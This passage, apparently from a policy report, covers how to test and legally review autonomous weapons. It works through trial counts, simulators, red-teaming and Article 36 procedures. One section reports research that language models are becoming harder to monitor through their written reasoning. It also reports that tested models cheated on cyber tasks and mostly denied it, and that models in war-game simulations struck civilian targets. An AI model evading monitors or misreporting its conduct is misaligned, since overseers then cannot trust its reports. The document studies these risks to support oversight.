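Version A must cancel its attack if its sensors show people leaving the vehicle, with at most 1 missed cancellation in 100 staged exits. Under this wording, an aircraft whose sensors are too poor to detect anyone leaving could never fail. The testers should instead judge each run by whether people left the vehicle, using their own cameras to check.

The testers also have to decide how to count some awkward cases. If a hatch opens a tenth of a second before the charge would go off, no software could react in time, so the plan might count only exits that begin at least one second before detonation. If the aircraft never finds the vehicle, the run doesn't test cancelling and shouldn't count as a success. If a sensor breaks and the aircraft attacks anyway, the run should still count, because the same fault in war would kill the crew, even though the maker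 will be tempted to call the run invalid and repeat it. The testers should write these rules down before the first flight, when nobody knows whom they will favour.

Test conditions might include daylight, dusk, night, smoke, different vehicles, and crews who climb out of the top or the rear. If the testers draw each run at random from these conditions, in the proportions they expect in use, they can use the results to estimate how well the system will keep to its limits in use.

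### How many trials

Suppose the aircraft's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, *n* must be so large that an aircraft failing exactly 1 per cent of the time would get through at most 5 per cent of the time:

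*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1*

The testers therefore need 299 trials with no failures. They would need 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the right number. "95 per cent confidence" means that an aircraft no better than the limit would pass at most 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the aircraft is good enough.

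A plan that allows no failures is hard on good aircraft as well as bad ones. Allowing one or two failures costs more trials but treats a good aircraft more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

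An aircraft that is twice as good as the requirement will probably fail all three plans. To pass reliably, it has to be several times better than the requirement, and customers should expect to pay for that.

The testers must choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 trials but allow themselves to extend the test to 473 after one failure, an aircraft with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5. The chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 per cent if the maker may take the 299-trial test up to ten times without improving anything. If the maker changes the software after a failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier clean runs tested a different product.

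The time needed for trials limits what testers can prove. A computer might need one night to run the 30,000 simulations that check whether version B uses only the approved charge setting. The system may break the minimum distance from a person at most 1 time in 1,000, so testers would need 2,995 flights with dummies, which would take about 300 days at ten flights a day. To test version B's duty to spare people who are out of the fight, they need at least 299 trials for surrender and 299 for incapacity, or 598 together.

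Because the limits on civilian harm apply to forecasts, the testers also have to check the forecasts. Suppose version A's software puts the chance of ten or more civilian deaths at no more than 1 in 1,000. The testers would have to collect 2,995 scenes that it rated this way and find that none of them led to that many deaths. They can only do that in simulation, where the result depends on how well the simulator represents people and buildings.

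### When 300 trials are worth 19

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which real trials rarely are. Suppose ten actors each lie motionless beside a rifle 30 times, and version B correctly holds fire in all 300 scenes. If the recogniser's mistakes depend on a person's build, clothing or posture, the thirtieth scene with the same actor adds little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per actor and *ρ* measures how alike one actor's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 scenes per actor and *ρ* at 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 trials count as about 19 independent ones. With no failures, they support a failure rate below about 15 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would support. With 100 actors and three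 scenes each, the same number of trials would count as 150 and support a rate below 2 per cent. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test without failures, because every actor's results are the same, so they need an estimate from earlier tests that had failures.

Simulation makes this mistake easy to make on a huge scale. If a program replays the same scene 3,000 times, those runs count as only one trial. Randomly varying the wind and light helps, but it tests only the conditions that the programmers thought to vary.

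Even independent trials can mislead if the mix of conditions in war is different. Suppose version A misses 0.2 per cent of exits in clear air and 4 per cent in smoke. If 20 per cent of the trials take place in smoke, the average is 0.96 per cent, just within the limit. On a battlefield where 70 per cent of the attacks happen in smoke, the same version misses 2.86 per cent. Reporting the results for smoke separately would reveal the problem, and the state could then forbid attacks in smoke or ask for a better sensor.

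This has happened to target recognition before. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on weapons reviews, cites a 2008 American task force report which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but was unreliable on real data. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, so the finding is no guide to today's error rates, but it is still just as easy to mistake good laboratory results for reliability on real data. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It advises the offices that run weapons programmes to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. That is sensible for choosing what to measure, but it makes it harder to fix thresholds in advance. A programme can do both if it revises its measures only between test campaigns.

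### Simulators, ranges, adversaries and shadow flights

Simulation is the only method that can supply tens of thousands of runs, and it can stage scenes too dangerous or too rare to arrange with people. The simulator may be wrong, but testers can check it by running the same kind of scene on a range. Suppose the simulator predicts that version A will miss 0.5 per cent of exits, but version A misses six of 300 staged exits. If the simulator were right, version A would miss 1.5 on average, and would miss six or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests. Until someone finds the cause of the discrepancy, successful simulated runs are no evidence that the aircraft can cancel an attack.

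Range trials use the real aircraft and sensors with an inert charge. They catch faults that a simulator leaves out, such as vibration that blurs the camera. But they are slow, and everyone taking part knows what is supposed to happen. An actor pretending to be unconscious doesn't bleed, and one who has already surrendered many times that day may do it more neatly than a terrified person would.

Both methods sample conditions more or less at random, whereas an enemy would look for the worst one, so some testers should try to make the system fail. For version B, they might discover that the system mistakes a medic carrying stretcher poles for a man with a rifle, or that a cheap radio makes the aircraft misjudge its position. If they find 2 failures in 50 attempts, they can't infer a failure rate of 4 per cent, because they chose attempts likely to cause failures, and an enemy who knows a trick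 can use it every time. They should judge each trick by how hard it was to find, whether it works repeatedly, and who gets hurt when it does.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires such attacks in live-fire testing. They include deceiving the system (evasion), corrupting the data it learns from (data poisoning), and questioning it to extract information.

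In shadow use, the software runs alongside human operators in real operations but controls no weapon. An unarmed version B could circle over a battle and log whom it would have attacked, while soldiers independently judge the same people. This is the only method that tests the software on real enemies in real terrain, and its mistakes don't kill anyone.

Studying rare events with shadow flights takes many encounters, though. If 2 per cent of the people the aircraft meets are out of the fight, the testers need about 14,950 encounters to observe 299 such people. The soldiers' judgement can also be wrong, since they may miss the same half-hidden white cloth. They shouldn't see the software's answer before giving their own, or they may simply agree with it. The enemy also has no reason yet to adapt to an aircraft that has never attacked anyone, so the failure rate may rise once the enemy does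 adapt.

A reasonable plan is to run most of the tests in simulation, check the simulator against range trials, have hostile testers look for problems not found in either, and finish with shadow flights. Testers should add a new family of scenes to the simulator for each surprise in the later stages.

### What American guidance requires

The United States has published detailed guidance on such testing. Its instructions and manuals set out what testing must cover, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

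The 2024 manual is strictest about data. Developers train and tune a model on some data sets and share another with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see. This set has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and contain examples unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time. For version B, it could include films of uniforms, terrain and gestures that the system's maker has never had.

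Several other provisions would catch faults likely in this kind of aircraft. Testers must examine the model inside the complete system and consider whether shrinking it to fit the aircraft's computer has changed how it behaves. They must also allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces two different models, which means a test result applies only to the trained copy tested. They also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. After the system enters service, they must support monitoring and detect when incoming data drift from the test data. The system may also need a way to return to an earlier version.

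The manual leaves the choice of measures to each programme's test strategy, so version B's maker could not copy a failure rate from it. The main qualities to be tested are effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. A result of 90 deaths per 100 attacks would normally count as better on lethality than 40. The same live-fire data could support a cap on deaths, but only if the plan included one. The manual describes system safety in terms of "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems", which omits both civilians and the fighters under attack. It contains no measure of injury to fighters, though testers must also satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons where that directive applies.

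The manual, as issued in December 2024, also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. If version B learned how to approach a target by reinforcement learning, the manual would not cover that behaviour. Yet software trained this way might learn, without being programmed to, that detonating 1 metre away stops the most people.

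Two 2025 Department of Defense guidebooks on developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building a system, add advice on people. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for tests of emergent behaviour, of how people and machines work together, and of "calibrated trust", meaning that operators rely on a system about as much as it deserves. An operator who approves every second strike that version B proposes would fail a test of calibrated trust. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers the difficulties of removing the operator or greatly reducing the operator's role.

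The 2024 manual is of little use without people to apply it, and the office that issued it, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, faced large staff cuts five months later. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). CBS News reports in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supported the office with research, was told that all its tasks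 for the office were ending.

A year later, Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Hegseth may have been right about some of the redundancy, but a small office is most likely to fall behind on work that needs scarce specialists, such as checking whether 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 19.

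DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a more ambitious project called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), for which it awarded seven contracts (DARPA, 2024). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system and how ready a given system is to operate in it. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for a breakdown of ethical values, methods of evaluation, benchmarks and a prototype evaluation system. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares the intended framework to the readiness levels engineers have used for new technology since the 1970s.

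A programme of that length that began with the December 2024 awards would be finishing about now, but it does not yet seem to have released a benchmark that version B's maker could use. A sound scale of difficulty would be valuable because testers have no agreed way to measure how much harder one set of scenes is than another. A failure rate of 1 per cent means little if every actor in the test surrendered in sunlight with both arms raised.

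### Ninety simulated crises

The manual excludes generative AI, including the language models behind chatbots, although armed forces are acquiring these models for planning. Drinkall built one of the few tests that apply targeting law to language models. It covers models that would advise a commander or plan strikes, not software aboard an aircraft.

Each simulation is an air war crisis among six unnamed nations, all played by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chooses up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Between turns, another model summarises what has happened. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 ten times each in each of three regional settings, for a total of 90 simulations.

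A run counts as a breach of the rule of distinction if it includes at least one strike on a civilian target. To measure tolerance of civilian harm, Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected casualties, the average from three historical attacks on similar places. The numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with a breach | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average harm score, turns 1–4 | Average harm score, turns 10–14 |
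|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region, though some models attacked more dual-use targets outside the South China Sea.

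How bad these results look depends on how a failure is defined. One run allows up to 252 actions (six nations, 14 turns, three actions each), so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes amount to about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions. But two-thirds of its runs, each covering one crisis, contained a breach. The share of runs with a breach matters more to a commander who would use the model throughout a crisis, because even one strike on a hospital is unacceptable.

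The strikes also come in clusters. All 27 of Gemini-2.5's civilian strikes occurred in 5 of its 30 runs. If they had occurred independently at the same average rate, about 59 per cent of its runs would have contained at least one. Something in a few crises, perhaps retaliation, seems to make further civilian strikes likely, and a tester who counted single actions as independent trials would miss it. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 30 runs. The 95 per cent interval for Gemini-2.5's breach rate runs from about 6 to 35 per cent. Even if a model had no breaches in 30 runs, a tester could conclude only that its breach rate was probably below 10 per cent.

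Drinkall acknowledges the design's limits. Half the actions on the list are strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and there is no human baseline, so nobody knows whether officers given the same list would do better. The harm scores ignore the time of day, warnings and how many people are present. Because each kind of target has one fixed score, the rise over a run means the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target, not that they forecast more deaths and accepted them. The score is also an average per strike, so a model that bombed a hundred bridges would score 5, lower than the 30 for one that bombed a single railway station.

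For the unnecessary-suffering rule, the larger gap is that military targets have no harm score. A model could choose the deadliest way to attack a barracks every time without changing any of the four measures. The measures also leave out military advantage, so they can't test proportionality. Someone could extend the test by offering several ways to attack the same military target, listing the expected deaths and military effect of each, and counting how often a model chooses a deadlier option that achieves no more. Version B's settings at 5, 2 and 1 metres would make a harder case, because the deadlier settings there also achieve slightly more military effect.

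Developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Greater ability doesn't determine which targets a model will choose, and the large differences among the three suggest that results for one are a poor guide to another. An army that wants to use a newer model has to repeat the test on that exact model, with its own instructions and data.

### What written reasoning is worth

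Drinkall's models also wrote down their reasons for each choice, and Drinkall saved these for later study. Many current language models produce such a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a tester might hope to learn from it whether a model took the law into account. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reading this text for signs of intended misbehaviour is promising but misses some, and that the opportunity to monitor models this way could be fragile.

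It has since become weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control, and that better basic training makes models better at reasoning without writing anything down. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

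The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

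A soldier decides within seconds whether a man lying beside a rifle can still fight. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning could probably make that decision without writing anything down either, though the two tasks may not compare neatly. Even if the model did write out some reasoning, that reasoning might not be what determined its decision.

Asking the model afterwards whether it kept to its limits is not a reliable test either. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

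Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of failure than of compliance. If a planning model writes that a building is a hospital and then recommends bombing it, the testers have found a serious failure, and they should read the text for such failures. They learn very little from a text full of careful remarks about civilians, and they should not count any run as a success because of it.

Testers can learn more from a model's written reasoning by checking it against the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recommends an attack and writes that the man was holding a rifle. The testers then show it the same scene with the rifle on the ground and his hands empty. If they do this with 100 pairs of scenes and the model still recommends the attack in 30 of them, the stated reason was at best incomplete in those 30. Testers can also use paired scenes on systems that write nothing. Version B's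 recogniser, for example, may be an image classifier with no written reasoning. If its maker adds a language model to explain its decisions, the explanation comes from a different program from the one that chose the target.

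## Carrying out the weapons review

The maker of the two aircraft now has requirements, test results and a list of the software choices that affect injury. A state that wants to use either aircraft must decide whether this evidence is good enough. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state can choose who determines this and how.

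### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. That figure comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. Some states may conduct reviews without disclosing them. When Lawand and colleagues wrote the ICRC's guide in 2006, only six states had shared their written procedures with the ICRC.

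This poor record weakens the argument that Article 36 binds states outside the Protocol as customary law. Customary law comes from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside to show whether they would follow the rule anyway. Buchan knows of only two non-parties that review weapons, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but doesn't say that the law requires them.

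The ICRC also derives a duty to review from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks it supports a narrower duty, under which a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying it, and only against humanitarian law. That seems right, because a government can't keep unlawful weapons away from its troops without finding out which ones are unlawful. For an American maker, the full review is a requirement of policy, which the government can change without leaving a treaty.

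### What sets off a review, and what it covers

A review should begin while the weapon is still an idea. A lawyer who sees the concept for version B, the aircraft that attacks armed people, can question the 1-metre detonation setting before anyone pays for it. Lawand and colleagues recommend further reviews as the design develops, and in any case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. A buyer can't rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review, so it should make the purchase conditional on receiving the raw test data.

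The reviewers have to examine the munition, the software, the settings and the intended use together. States broadly agree that "weapon" includes the weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a targeting sensor as part of the missile that uses it. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. On that reasoning, version B's recogniser is part of the weapon. But a 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", so a literal reader could leave the recogniser out.

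Reviewers who include the software still have to decide what to check about it. The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland proposes a functional approach, which starts from the tasks that software takes over from people. Reviewers list which of these tasks the law regulates, match each with its rule, and look for evidence that the system can perform the task lawfully where forces will use the system. For version B, picking out a fighter falls under distinction, and noticing a surrender falls under the protection of people who are *hors de combat*. A traditional review could leave both tasks to the soldier who carries out the attack, but version B attacks without a soldier.

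This approach suits autonomous weapons well, but it requires reviewers to judge in advance some matters that depend on the particular attack. Trials can't show that version A will always assess proportionality correctly, because proportionality depends on the military value of each vehicle. Where testing can't show that software performs a task lawfully, a person should keep the task. In version A, a commander keeps part of the proportionality judgment by setting the limit on civilian deaths.

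### The reviewers and the rules they apply

Article 36 allows a committee, a single official or even a commander in the field to conduct the review. Lawand and colleagues recommend involving lawyers, doctors, weapons engineers, environmental experts and military staff. Buchan doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system, even with a legal adviser, because the technical experts would be too far away. The reviewers also need some independence, but most of the states that have published their procedures place the review under the defence ministry, which also buys the weapons.

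Reviewers first check whether any rule bans the specific weapon. For version B, they check the rules on undetectable fragments and small explosive projectiles. They then apply the general rules, including those on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and damage to the environment. Buchan also includes human rights law, which might matter for an aircraft that films everyone beneath it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can justify rejecting a weapon. The clause is a treaty passage that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. The ICRC's guide treats it as a possible ground for rejection, while Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only to interpret other rules. On the ICRC's view, a reviewer might refuse version B, whatever the trials show, because the public finds machines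 that hunt people abhorrent, though few defence ministries would accept that reason on its own.

Reviewers only have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost anything. But the review has to cover cases where version B attacks an unconscious man because its recogniser missed him. This isn't misuse, because the aircraft has worked as built, with an error rate that its maker could measure.

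Some states also consider possible future laws. British reviewers try to account for likely legal developments, and Norway's rules cover law that may soon bind the country. Both policies save money, and both count against version B while governments are still debating a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### What evidence to demand

The guide calls for a full technical description, the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects, and data on health and the environment. Reviewers should also be able to order tests. US Army rules required developers to conduct experiments, including wound studies, when the Army's chief lawyer asked for them.

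For an autonomous weapon, the file should also list the software choices and their permitted values, and include a dated test plan to show that the thresholds were set before the results were known.

Buchan lists four reasons why an AI system may still surprise its reviewers. Its developers may not know why it acts as it does, its training data may be incomplete or biased, it may keep learning, and an enemy may deceive or hack it. He suggests that without a technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". This is too pessimistic about the conditions that were tested, since a bad aircraft is unlikely to pass enough independent trials by luck. But his warning does apply to conditions that the trials left out. For example, an explanation of how the recogniser detects surrender could reveal that it depends on seeing bare hands and would fail in winter, when people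 wear gloves.

### Approval, conditions or refusal

Reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for changes or refuse it. Lawand and colleagues think a state can hardly justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable finding, because the question is a legal one. Conditions should go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where the people using the weapon will see them.

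Buchan thinks a main purpose of the review is to tell commanders how they can lawfully use an AI system, as well as to decide whether they may have it. He imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers would give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in suitable conditions.

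Such advice is useful, but it has less effect on an autonomous weapon than on an ordinary one. A commander can follow a checklist before launch, but can't consult it an hour later, when it has started raining and the vehicle encounters someone. Reviewers should require the software to enforce every condition the machine can measure. Buchan's vehicle measures its own speed, so its maker can prevent it from firing above the tested limit.

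A condition can also be stricter than the law. Buchan would bar autonomous incendiary weapons from attacking people. The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, allows incendiaries to be used against people when no less harmful weapon could feasibly put them out of action. An autonomous weapon would have to judge whether that exception applied to each person, so a complete bar is easier to build into the weapon and to check.

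### Three national procedures

The table compares three procedures. It is based mainly on the rules that Lawand and colleagues described in 2006, some of which may have changed. For the United States and Australia, it adds newer material on autonomy.

| | United States | Australia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Chief lawyer of the service acquiring the weapon | Head of the defence force's legal service | A delegation appointed by the government, with some members from outside the defence ministry |
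| Scope | Weapons and weapon systems | Weapons, including targeting devices | Arms projects |
| Autonomy | Extra approval by senior officials | Legal review throughout the weapon's life | No separate procedure described |
| Challenge | The Pentagon's General Counsel can review the opinion | None described | Appeal to the government |
| Records | Permanent files | A register with a copy of every review | Open under press-freedom law, with exceptions |

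Sweden's reviewers are the most independent of the three, and they can open a review without a request. Australia's procedure suits software best because it accounts for changes to the weapon after purchase.

In the United States, autonomous weapons go through the ordinary legal review. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires proposals for them to pass a senior review unless they qualify for an exemption. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the directive's 2023 revision.

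According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve a covered system before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Senior officials therefore have two chances to stop a weapon like version B, but they weigh policy as well as law, and some also run the programmes that buy weapons.

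It is hard to know how much the senior review has achieved. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or developers had kept their designs within the exemptions. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

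The directive is now under revision. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memo that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military use of AI. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert treats the memo as part of a wider retreat from restraint. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version. Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 definition in November.

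Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, and Tan (2026) agrees in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update. Critics worry about what the Pentagon might remove. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the existing directive ensures weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow termination and resist manipulation. The six questions in his letter cover friendly fire, enemy manipulation, allies and civilians, but none concerns injury to enemy fighters. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for review and verification into law, making them harder to remove by memorandum.

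### Software that only advises

A decision-support system applies no force, so it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. It may still be a "means" of warfare, which Buchan, following McClelland, defines as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a military force's offensive capability.

Buchan applies this definition to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts and officers make the final decisions, but Buchan concludes that all three systems need review because they help determine whom and what the army attacks. He thinks the review of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each strike, since the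 system leads them to places where families live.

The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers could reach the opposite conclusion without misapplying their own rules. A practical argument for their position is that modern headquarters use software for almost everything, and a small legal office can't review all of it. Even Buchan's broader definition leaves out systems that only map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate, because he does not count them as part of the targeting process.

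This exclusion doesn't work well for version A, which attacks armoured vehicles. Before launch, staff load a map with a no-attack circle around every house. If the mapping software misses a house, the aircraft may attack a tank beside that house. A better test is whether an error in the software could change who gets hurt, or how badly, without anyone being likely to notice. Under this test, the mapping software would need a review, and so would a program that recommended detonation distances, even if an operator approved every recommendation. A program that schedules the aircraft's maintenance usually wouldn't need one.

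### When a change needs a new review

Nobody disputes that a state must review an entirely new weapon. For an existing one, Buchan would require another review if the state's legal obligations change or if there is a "material" change to the weapon. He would count it as material if software that defends a state's own networks gained the ability to attack an enemy's, but not if engineers made an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He therefore rejects the continuous review throughout a system's life that Australia's 2024 guide and an article by Copeland and two colleagues support.

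His drone example shows the problem with relying on the purpose of a change. A lighter version B might brake later and detonate closer to people. Its engineers would need to run the injury comparison to know whether the change was material. That is a routine engineering check, and lawyers need to see the update only if it finds a difference. Much of the dispute disappears if engineers monitor the weapon continuously and lawyers review it when something important changes.

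The December 2025 draft elements come close to this arrangement. The GGE on LAWS proposed that states review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Including effects is valuable because it covers a navigation update that increases deaths without changing the target profile. The text doesn't define "significant", so each state would still have to choose a figure for the threshold.

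For version B, the rule might work like this:

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New carrying case | No | It affects neither targets nor injuries |
| Lighter battery | If tests show a difference | The aircraft may stop closer to people |
| Average detonation distance falls from 5 to 4 metres | Yes | More people are likely to die |
| Target profile adds another type of rifle | Yes | The aircraft will attack different people |
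| Same software in a new country | Yes, unless the first review covered it | Clothing and gestures may differ |
| The state joins a relevant treaty | Yes | The law has changed |

The last two changes involve no update, so a ministry that starts reviews only when engineers change the software would miss them. Under Belgium's rules, a weapon goes back to the committee whenever relevant new information appears, which would include hospital records showing unusually severe wounds.

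Learning in the field is harder to handle because the system changes without anyone deciding to change it. Lundgren and Wood think weapons that can alter their own programs in real time almost certainly can't undergo the testing required before a military may field them. If 20 aircraft each learned from their own flights, they would soon be 20 different weapons. Repeating a 299-trial test on all of them would take 5,980 trials, and each aircraft's results would be out of date after its next flight. The draft elements would require a human to intervene before a system could significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time learning.

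The practical solution is to freeze the software before launch. The aircraft can record sensor data, which engineers can use to train a new version at base. They then test it against the version that the reviewers approved, and every aircraft receives the same update. The army adapts to the enemy somewhat more slowly, but it knows which version its aircraft are running.

### The decision on the two aircraft

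Suppose the reviewing state is a party to the Protocol, applies the alternatives test, and has not adopted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Version A has passed 299 independent trials in clear air without missing a cancellation when people left the vehicle, but it missed 4 per cent of exits in smoke. The reviewers approve version A on these conditions:

1. Forces use only the tested software and settings. Any update that changes targets or injuries comes back for review.
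2. The software blocks attacks in smoke.
3. The aircraft does not arm until a named commander has set the limits on civilian harm and loaded a no-attack map less than 24 hours old.
4. Forces use it only where the enemy's vehicles are of types included in the trials.
5. The unit sends the log and film of every attack to the reviewers within seven days. The approval expires after a year.

They accept the heavy fragments in the charge because these smash the vehicles' sights and antennas.

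The reviewers send version B back for three reasons. First, the 2-metre and 1-metre settings cause avoidable deaths, because the 5-metre setting kills far fewer people and still meets the staff officers' requirement to stop at least 80 people in 100. Second, the heavy fragments enlarge wounds without any benefit, since a model with light fragments stops just as many people. Third, the maker's evidence that version B spares people who are out of the fight consists of 300 scenes with only ten actors, too few to support the required failure rate of 1 per cent.

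Conditions could fix the first problem, because the maker can lock the detonation distance, but they couldn't fix the third. An operator ordered not to use version B near wounded people would need to know where the wounded are, and the operator hasn't seen the people the aircraft will find. The maker may resubmit version B with a lighter charge, a single 5-metre setting, software that attacks only people who are firing, and new trials for surrender and incapacity with many more actors. A state that had adopted the ICRC's proposed ban would refuse version B without needing any trials.

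### How a failed review shows

Outsiders may never see the reviewers' reasoning, but they can see some signs of a poor review, such as a condition that nobody can verify. No log could prove that a unit had broken a prudent-sounding condition like "Use only where few civilians are present." The 24-hour limit on version A's map is cruder, but an inspector can check it in a minute.

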